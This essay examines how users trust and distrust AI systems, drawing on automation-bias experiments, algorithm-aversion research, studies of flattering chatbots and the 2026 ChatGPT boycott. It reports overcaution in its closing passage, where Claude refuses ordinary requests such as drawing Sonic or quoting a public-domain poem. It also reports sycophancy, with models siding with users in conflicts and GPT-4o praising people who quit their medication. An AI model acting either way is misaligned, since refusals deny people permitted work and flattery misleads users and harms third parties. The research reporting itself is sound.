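Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates how wary people are from how well they discriminate. Call it a hit when someone avoids a dangerous system, and a false alarm when she avoids a safe one. If H is her hit rate and F her false-alarm rate, two numbers describe her behavior:

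d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. The first number, d′, is her ability to tell the systems apart. The second, c, is her threshold for avoiding one. A lower c means she avoids all systems more readily. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes the same formulas for scoring how well people catch mistakes in AI-assisted work.

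Suppose a user avoids half of all dangerous systems and a tenth of safe ones, and then a scandal makes her more distrustful.

| | Dangerous systems avoided | Safe systems avoided | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| After, with blanket distrust | 80% | 33% | 1.28 | −0.20 |
| After, with calibrated distrust | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Blanket distrust lowers a user's threshold for rejecting a system without making her better at telling safe systems from dangerous ones. She avoids more of the dangerous systems, but she also gives up about a quarter of the safe ones she had been using. Calibrated distrust makes her better at telling them apart, so she keeps the safe ones.

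A user cuts her use of dangerous systems by the same amount whether she distrusts only those systems or all AI systems. When use of a product falls after a scandal, an analyst needs to check whether people also left comparable products with better records to tell which kind of distrust caused the fall.

A user with a d′ of zero can't tell safe systems from unsafe ones at all. If she goes from avoiding 20% of systems to avoiding 60%, she halves her use of both kinds, so unsafe ones make up the same share of her use as before.

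The right threshold for trusting an answer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. Doubting every answer wastes time when the question is about a crossword clue but makes sense when it is about a drug dose.

### Following a machine that is wrong

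Psychologists were studying over-reliance on machines long before chatbots. In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator, keeping a target centered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computerized aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were, according to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the research.

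On six of the 100 events, the aid failed to alert students when it should have. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times (65%). These are errors of commission, and almost a quarter of the students made all six.

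The students estimated that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%. A questionnaire would therefore have shown that they trusted it less than it deserved, even though they were following it against better evidence. Professional pilots showed the same gap between opinion and behavior, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). In simulated flights, nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. Afterwards they wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

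Yet the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not. People can show automation bias and still be safer with a machine than without it, so counting the accidents in which someone followed bad advice is not enough to show that a system is unsafe.

People can follow a machine even after watching it fail. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a study of 42 volunteers, most of them college students. A robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. Then artificial smoke filled the hallway, an alarm sounded, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteer had entered through. All 26 people in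 the main experiment followed it, although half had just seen it get lost. In further trials, participants began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and some still followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture. Anyone who guessed that the fire was staged had little reason to disobey, so the study may exaggerate how readily people would follow a robot in a real fire.

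### Abandoning a machine that is right

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found people making the opposite mistake. In most of the experiments, participants used business students' application data to forecast how well the students had done. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Participants then chose whether their bonus pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's (usually their own). Before choosing, some saw the model's performance on practice cases, some the human's, some both, and some neither.

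In all four experiments that varied whether people saw the model's results, those who had seen them were less likely to bet on the model. Most had no good reason to abandon it, since 83% of the 741 people who saw both sets of results had seen the model beat the human. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

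People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its output slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers had 288 people forecast high school students' scores on a math test, and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Those who could make adjustments changed the forecasts by less than half the allowed amount on average, and they forecast more accurately as a result, because the model was better than they were. But a company could presumably use the same method to get people to accept a dangerous product, by adding a control that makes users comfortable without reducing the hazard.

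Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people favor algorithms to begin with. They asked participants for an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other participants. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the results of a similar experiment, those researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

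Much of the conflict between Logg's and Dietvorst's findings arises because people start out willing to trust an algorithm and lose confidence when they see it make mistakes. Logg's participants had no record of the algorithm's errors. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform also tended to prefer it to the human, or were indifferent.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. When Logg and colleagues offered participants a choice between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent distrust of machines is confidence in oneself, which can lead to worse judgments. In another experiment, 70 US national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate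 as a result.

People's willingness to use AI also depends on the task. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites research that links algorithm aversion with subjective or emotional tasks and with high-risk decisions. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which MIT Sloan summarizes, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task, such as predicting a product's sales, needs no personal touch.

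Aversion to AI is small when averaged over all these conditions. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found that people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favorably than to its human counterparts. With a difference of that size, if one person rates an AI and another rates its human counterpart, the AI gets the better rating about 44% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues add that aversion is changing fast and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

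The flight simulator and the forecasting task probably gave such different results because participants had different amounts of time and saved different amounts of effort by following the machine. Dietvorst's participants saw each error in plain figures and then made one unhurried choice. Skitka's students were busy with a joystick, and relying on the aid meant they didn't have to watch the gauges. Everyday use of AI is more like the simulator until a failure makes the news, and then more like the forecasting task. The same person could therefore rely on a chatbot too much for a year, then too little for the month after a scandal.

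### Faulty advice from language models

Recent trials show that doctors have trouble recognizing bad advice from a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

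Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the three affected cases, the loss on each of those was about 28 points. But the trial compared flawed advice with error-free advice, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that does make that comparison. In that study, incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy to well below what people achieved unaided.

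Experience helps users catch a system's errors, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real products may make fewer errors, which would give users fewer chances to become suspicious.

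Other doctors ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through similar cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Experiments that contain only bad advice, or only good advice, can't measure calibration. In a trial of bad advice, for example, a doctor who rejects everything would look excellent. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pooling ten datasets that contain both kinds, covering more than 41,000 decisions on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. People and the AI initially disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their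 own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

They rejected 80% of the bad advice and 66% of the good, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4. They were wary of the AI but not very good at telling its bad advice from its good advice. On these averages, always deferring to the AI would have produced 21 correct answers in every 34 disagreements, compared with about 17 or 18 from people's own choices.

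Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI decide separately, then having a second person settle any disagreement. This was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall, because nobody has to judge the advice itself. But it is less suited to catching dangerous mistakes, because the second person often made the same error as the AI. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice.

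There is less evidence from clinics. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies use written cases or structured tasks. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real consultations. It found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment and the notes of those who didn't, which suggests that physicians weren't simply copying the assessment. But that analysis looked for copying in general, so it provides little evidence about whether physicians would catch a serious mistake.

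Trust also depends on things unrelated to safety. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues showed 364 people an AI sorting 14 images for a military or a social media task. Most groups saw one mistake, in which the AI flagged something harmless as dangerous. Trust averaged 3.27 out of 5 in the groups assigned minor errors and 3.03 in those assigned severe ones, which is sensible because severe errors make a system more hazardous. But trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, even though the order of the images has no bearing on how dangerous the system is. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by making sessions end well. The effect was clear only in the military task, and participants rated their trust without having to act on it.

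### When users prefer the worse system

Users in the cases so far wanted accurate answers, but flattery may draw them to the more harmful system by the very trait that makes it harmful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was at fault. The voters had blamed the poster in every case, but on average the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

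The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who used the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. The other person in the conflict is also harmed but never sees the conversation. The experiment measured people's intentions after a single chat, so it cannot show whether they would tire of the praise.

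Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might undermine a user's judgment, for example by confirming a user's belief that they are being persecuted or by writing a personal message that the user apparently sent word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgment. A company that trains on those ratings, or a customer who chooses a chatbot by them, could end up with a chatbot that is more likely to undermine users' judgment.

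On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising absurd business ideas and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In a later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a trial had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had thought its behavior felt slightly off.

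That August OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users demanded it back, some saying they had lost a friend, and the company promptly restored it for paying subscribers. The version they missed was not the April update, and some preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it, so their demand doesn't show that people want to be flattered. They were also a minority. When OpenAI announced early in 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, although users on free plans did not have the option.

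The April complaints show that users can recognize flattery when it is crude enough to look ridiculous. The flattery in Cheng's experiments was milder, and participants mistook it for quality.

### How many uses it takes to learn

Suppose a user has no taste for flattery and checks everything. Two chatbots give seriously wrong answers to 1% and 3% of her questions about medicines, and she has a pharmacist verify every answer. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of checked answers she needs from each chatbot:

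n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates, and 7.85 reflects the usual standards of a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With error rates of 0.01 and 0.03, n is about 770 questions per chatbot. If she asks each chatbot five questions a day, that takes five months.

If the rates are 1 and 3 in 10,000, she needs to check about 78,000 answers from each chatbot, which would take 43 years at the same pace. In both cases, she would expect to see about eight errors from the better chatbot and 23 from the worse one. She learns from the errors she sees, so the rarer they are, the longer she has to wait for enough of them.

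She could act on weaker evidence, but she would still learn little from experience. Suppose she uses just one chatbot and thinks its rate of serious errors is equally likely to be 1 or 3 in 10,000. After she checks 1,000 answers and finds no serious error, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 45%. A single serious error among those answers would have raised it to 71%. About three-quarters of people who use a chatbot with the higher rate 1,000 times will see no serious error, so they could sincerely recommend it to their friends.

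This is a best case, because real users check only some answers. If she verifies one in ten, she needs ten times as many uses. She may also check least where she most needs to, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Each update to the model also makes her record less relevant, and the flattering version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days.

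More experience with a chatbot may not help users recognize harm to other people at all. Someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister could be pleased with every answer, even if the answers harm her. His sister would have evidence of the harm, but she does not choose the chatbot.

Users can learn from news reports about failures they have not experienced, but one memorable case is almost no evidence of how often a system fails. It may also affect how they view other companies' AI.

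### Whether published evidence can do the job

Users don't need to rely on their own experience to get a large enough sample, because testers, auditors and incident databases can collect one for them. A group of hospitals could collect 78,000 checked answers far more easily than one patient could. Cheng and colleagues put more than 11,000 prompts to the models they studied and found a flaw that users tend to like. Sharma and colleagues had 1.5 million conversations, enough to estimate the rate of something that happens in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

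A test can only find what its designers thought to measure, though. OpenAI said that the April update did well in its standard tests before release, but that none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured flattery.

Rare harms also take many trials to measure. After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so she needs 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a product fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Testers can reduce this number by choosing difficult cases. If both chatbots fail a hundred times as often on those, rates of 1 and 3 in 10,000 become 1% and 3%, and 770 trials of each are enough to tell them apart. But the chatbot that does better on difficult cases may do worse on ordinary ones, so the comparison is reliable only if someone has checked that results on difficult cases predict results in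 ordinary use.

Incident reports avoid that problem because they come from actual use, but the number of reports depends on how many people use a system as well as how hazardous it is. In the Zou survey described earlier, ChatGPT was the main assistant for about eight times as many people as Claude. If the two were equally hazardous and each person used them equally heavily, ChatGPT would generate about eight times as many incidents.

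Dividing reports by use doesn't fully solve this, because some companies look harder for errors than others. Suppose a careful company's product causes 100 serious errors per million uses, and one in ten comes to light. A less careful company's product causes 300, and one in fifty comes to light. For every million uses, the public sees ten reports about the careful company's product and six about the other. Users who trusted those figures would move to the more dangerous product, and the careful company would have a reason to look less hard. Before relying on such a comparison, an analyst should ask who had to report errors and whether anyone looked for those that users had missed.

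Users also have to act on what they learn. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) models someone who must decide whether a statement is a lie and can use an AI's guess instead of her own. She relies on whichever she thinks is more accurate. If she already believes the AI is more accurate, learning its true accuracy changes her choice only if that accuracy is lower than her own. By the same logic, a patient who considers a chatbot far better than guesswork will keep using it after learning that its error rate is 3% rather than 1%. But she might switch to another chatbot if she could see that the other one's error rate was 1%.

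The experiments suggest that general warnings do little to help people catch individual errors. Skitka's students knew that the aid was fallible, and the physicians in Pakistan had been trained to question AI, but neither group had a way of knowing which piece of advice was wrong. Explanations from the AI do not reliably provide one, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

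Choosing a product is easier, because the user only has to consult a trustworthy ranking once. A ranking of chatbots by serious errors could improve her choice even if she never learned to spot an error herself. To test this, researchers could record how much people use each product before and after the ranking is published. If the worst-rated products lose a larger share of their use than similar products with good ratings, people are responding to the differences in safety. If all of them lose about the same share, the ranking has only made people warier of AI.

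## Where people go when they leave an AI product

A safety ranking can change which chatbot people use only if they are willing to leave their current one. Paying customers often leave, even without a scandal. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used card records to track Americans' payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (the maker of Grok) from January 2021 to April 2026. Depending on the company, only 20% to 45% of customers were still paying it a year later.

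According to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Harvard study, OpenAI keeps its subscribers better than other AI companies do. About 77% of its new subscribers still pay after one month and 45% after a year, compared with nearly 70% after a year for Netflix and Spotify. OpenAI therefore loses an average of about 5% of its remaining subscribers each month between the first month and the twelfth. If 6,000 out of 100,000 established subscribers cancel in the month after a scandal, about 5,000 of them would probably have left anyway. It is easy to wrongly blame the scandal for all 6,000, because many of them will say they are leaving over it.

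Some ordinary turnover comes from people moving to better models. Switching rises around major releases, and 凤凰网 reports that the number of people switching to or renewing with OpenAI or Anthropic increases by about 25% in the month one of them releases a stronger model, and 23% in the next. Analysts should therefore check what rivals released in the two months before users appear to leave a company.

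Egan and colleagues also estimated how readily people substitute one service for another. Consumers differ a great deal in how much they value AI, but much less in their attachment to a particular company. Someone who values OpenAI's product tends to value Anthropic's too, with a correlation of 0.89, according to 凤凰网. It also reports that a company that raised its price by 10% would lose about 46% of its paying customers. This response to price is far stronger than the comparison of different models on OpenRouter suggested.

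These tastes matter when estimating how many people who cancel would stop paying for AI altogether, because someone who has been paying for ChatGPT is far more likely than the average American to want Claude. In April 2026, only 2.9% of consumers paid any of the four companies, and 2.4% paid OpenAI. If OpenAI's lost customers spread out in proportion to shares of all consumers, 99.5% would end up with no subscription and only one in 200 would pay a rival, which is hard to believe. Egan and colleagues use a model that allows for these differences in taste, and they find that consumers treat the services as increasingly close substitutes.

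People who cancel a $20 plan can also keep using AI through the free version of ChatGPT. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, points out that the card records exclude free users and company accounts and cannot show why anyone chose a tool. Some people also pay for several services at once. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, quotes a lawyer who compares them to a mechanic with more than one screwdriver. For these people, leaving ChatGPT may only mean opening another app they already have.

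### Dividing ChatGPT's lost use among its rivals

With Zou's survey of AI users, we can apply the share rule to free and paid use together. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58.2% of users in June 2026. The table divides ChatGPT's lost use among the alternatives in two ways, by how many people use each one as their main assistant and by how many used it at all in the past month.

| Alternative | Main assistant for | Share of ChatGPT's lost use | Used in past month by | Share of ChatGPT's lost use |
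|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 25.4% | 61% | 77.4% | 37% |
| Claude | 7.0% | 17% | 34.1% | 16% |
| Copilot | 4.1% | 10% | 35.0% | 17% |
| Grok | 1.8% | 4% | 19.9% | 10% |
| DeepSeek | 0.6% | 1% | 9.7% | 5% |
| Others | 2.9% | 7% | – | 15% |

The first division assumes that people who leave ChatGPT will choose a new main assistant the way everyone else does. The second assumes that they turn to something they already use, which seems more likely for a single task. Grok and DeepSeek receive 6% of the lost use in one case and 14% in the other. Neither division is a forecast, but the difference gives some idea of how much a plausible assumption can change the answer.

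Suppose, for illustration, that Grok and DeepSeek are the less careful alternatives for some task, and that all the others are 10% less hazardous than ChatGPT. Total harm then rises only if Grok and DeepSeek are more than 2.6 times as hazardous as ChatGPT under the first division, or more than 1.6 times under the second.

Both divisions leave out people who stop using AI for the task, because Zou surveyed only AI users. If a fifth of the lost use went to something harmless, the two break-even points would rise to about 7 and 3.3. So for most leading products, a small number of users moving to a reckless rival can do less harm than it seems to, if the larger groups move somewhere slightly better, but nobody has measured whether they do.

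People who leave because of distrust may also favor companies they trust. Among the 592 people in Zou's survey who ranked both, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT for trustworthiness. Of those who knew of Claude but had never used it, 41% placed it in their top three, compared with 76% of its users. The share rule doesn't account for these differences. A dispute between Anthropic and the US military had provided a test of the rule a few months before the survey.

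### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

By early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Claude on its classified networks. The department wanted to use AI for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted guarantees that nobody would use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. On February 26, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused to give up those two exclusions. According to the German broadcaster DW, a Pentagon spokesman wrote on social media the same day that the military had no interest in either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway.

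The next day President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's services. Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed within hours to supply the Pentagon instead. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the same two limits as Anthropic's, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and relied largely on existing law to define what was excluded.

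Many users were angry. A Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), and the Instagram account of a boycott campaign called QuitGPT gained about 10,000 followers, by its operator's count. The campaign's organizers soon claimed more than a million participants, but they included people who had only shared its messages, so the total doesn't measure cancellations.

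The most widely repeated figure comes from the analytics company Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, to almost four times Friday's number. The percentage doesn't show how many people uninstalled the app or what share of ChatGPT's users they were. Over the four days to March 3, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month.

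Lee's figures for actual use are much less dramatic than the uninstall figure. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but part of that was probably the weekend, and they were only 2% below the previous week. Visits to ChatGPT's website on Sunday were 17% lower than on Monday, February 23. Claude's visits rose 6% over the same period, so the weekend is unlikely to explain all of ChatGPT's decline.

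Claude's American downloads rose 37% on Friday and a further 51% on Saturday, when it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. On March 2 it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Anthropic also launched a tool that imports a user's saved memories from another chatbot (Engadget, *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*), which made switching easier.

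Both sets of numbers can be right because, according to Lee, ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%, and ChatGPT's loss would have been hard to distinguish from an ordinary slow day.

### What was left by summer

The analytics company Apptopia estimates each app's share of daily chatbot users in the United States. The estimates in the table come from its April report (*Gen AI Chatbots*, 2026) and its May report.

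| Share of US daily app users | January | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Gemini | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% |
| Claude | 1.5% | 10% | 13.1% |

Under the share rule, 46% of the share ChatGPT lost after January should have gone to Gemini and only 3% to Claude. Instead, Gemini's share barely moved and Claude's rose by 11.6 points, so size had little to do with where people went. Claude was an obvious choice for people who objected to what OpenAI had done, because Anthropic had just refused to do it.

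But Claude gained 11.6 points while ChatGPT lost 7.2, so Claude cannot have taken all its new users from ChatGPT. Apptopia's figures allow a rough calculation for March, when Claude grew fastest. Total daily use was 3.8% higher in April than in February, despite falling 1.5% in April, so it must have risen about 5% in March. For every 100 daily users across all the apps in February, Claude added about six and a half in March, and the other apps together lost about one. Even if everyone the other apps lost had moved from ChatGPT to Claude, they would account for only about a sixth of Claude's growth.

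A person who opens two apps on the same day is counted once for each, so some of the growth came from people adding Claude to the apps they already used. The share of ChatGPT's users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% in January to 3.7% in May, according to Apptopia's June report. Apptopia concludes that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users, but this is too strong, because ChatGPT's daily users had fallen 12% since the start of the year and anyone who deleted ChatGPT for Claude would not appear in a count of people who used both.

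People who kept both apps shifted some of their time as well. Apptopia's July report compares how long people used an app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second one. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT, while in every other pairing the report examined, time in the first app rose. If the 3.7% who used both had all cut back by that much, ChatGPT would have lost about half a percent of its total time.

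ChatGPT was also losing ground before the dispute. It had almost 52% of daily users in September 2025. If its share had kept falling at the pace it did between then and January, it would have reached about 40% in April without a boycott, two points above where it actually stood. The main cause of the earlier decline was probably Gemini, whose web traffic grew 28% in December 2025 while ChatGPT's shrank by 6%, as Fortune (2026) reported three weeks before the contract. (Gemini's growth seems to have been stronger on the web and abroad than in American apps.)

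The boycott doesn't explain all of the remaining two points either. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl in early February and released new models that month. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, reports that Anthropic's share of paying consumers tripled between January and April, after the release of Claude 4.6. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's US App Store on January 28. By Lee's figures, it was already in about the top 25 on February 22, four days before Amodei's statement. Much of its climb therefore came before most people had a reason to join a boycott.

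Claude kept growing long after news coverage of the contract had faded. In Apptopia's June report, it had about 17% of American daily app use. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) describes card data in which Claude's paying customers were up 75% since January. That is less than the tripling in the other card data, perhaps because the two firms track different consumers. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) cites Sensor Tower figures that put worldwide market share at the end of May at 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude.

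A boycott alone should produce a jump followed by a plateau or a partial decline. Claude's line does jump, but its rise before and after looks more like the result of a popular product. People who joined in protest may also have stayed because they liked it, and recommended it to friends who had never heard of the contract. Earlier launches had also enlarged the market. A study of app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, described by the University of Maryland's Smith School, found little evidence that they were taking users from one another.

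The boycott most likely moved a small percentage of ChatGPT's American users, mostly to Claude, and made Claude known to many more people, who then used it alongside the AI products they already had. Comparing countries would give a better estimate. Anthropic released the same models in Canada and the United States, but fewer Canadians had reason to care about a contract concerning surveillance of Americans. If Claude grew much faster in the United States than in Canada in March, but no faster in February, the March difference would be a fair measure of the boycott's effect.

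### What the boycott could protect people from

Users distrusted OpenAI because of how it had behaved. No test had shown that ChatGPT's answers were more dangerous on February 28 than the day before, or more dangerous than Claude's. A man who moved his medical questions to Claude that weekend might have raised or lowered his own risk, depending on which chatbot gave safer answers. His departure did nothing directly to stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models for surveillance.

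Meanwhile, the Pentagon moved in the opposite direction, leaving Anthropic, whose restrictions it disliked, for OpenAI, which was willing to sign a contract. Whether OpenAI was less careful is disputed. OpenAI said its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's, because it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep its safety filters in place and involve staff with security clearances. Critics noted that the published terms forbade only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow other monitoring.

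OpenAI changed the terms within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On March 2, OpenAI published new language that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. The company also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's shifting account of the deal had raised more questions about what the company would be willing to do for the government.

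If the amendment does restrain surveillance, it may matter more to the public than where a few percent of ChatGPT's users went. It came too soon for OpenAI to have seen many subscriptions lapse, so fear of losing customers explains it better than actual losses, though the company also faced press criticism and had its own reasons to settle the matter quickly. App shares in April don't show the change in the contract, or that the customer with the most power to harm others went the opposite way from the consumers who left.

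### Leaving because of the safeguards

Consumers also sometimes leave a product because they find it too restrictive. They aren't showing distrust of its safety, so it is a mistake to count them as evidence that distrust drives people to careless companies. But distrust can cause such departures indirectly, when parents, journalists or regulators lose faith in a product, the company adds a safeguard to satisfy them, and users who wanted what the safeguard prevents go elsewhere.

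Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, is a likely example. In November 2025, after families had sued it over teenagers' suicides and other harm, it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations. The company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users. Some of these minors presumably stopped talking to chatbots, some lied about their age, and some moved to a companion app that didn't ask for it. Character.AI can count the accounts it has restricted, but it cannot tell from its records which of these a particular teenager did.

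Suppose 100 teenagers lose access to Character.AI, 30 of them switch to another companion app for the same number of hours, and the other 70 do something harmless. Total harm falls unless the other app is more than 3.3 times as hazardous as Character.AI was. If 80 switch, that threshold drops to 1.25 times, as in the earlier example. To find out which number of switchers is closer to the truth, researchers could ask a panel of teenagers, with their parents' consent, to share their phone-use records from before and after such a loss of access.

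In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play for everyone, after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* that users reacted as though their companion had become someone else, and that some of them mourned it. On Reddit, users compared other apps that still allowed erotic chat. These posts show that some people wanted a less restricted product, but they can't be used to estimate how many switched to one, because the angriest users post the most.

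In late March, after users complained, Replika loosened its restrictions and gave the feature back to people who had joined before February. User protests also forced OpenAI's reversal over GPT-4o in August 2025. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one user who said the model had helped with anxiety and depression. Both cases show that pressure from users does not always make products safer.

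Refusals can also drive away people with ordinary requests. The AI Downside's *‘Responsible AI at Work’* (2026), a collection of complaints from the forum Hacker News, includes one from a user whose free version of Claude wouldn't draw Sonic the Hedgehog because he is under copyright, although ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would. Claude blocked text for another user from a poetry book that had entered the public domain in January. In The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026), several people describe canceling Claude or the coding tool Cursor for OpenAI's Codex or for DeepSeek, a Chinese company's cheaper model.

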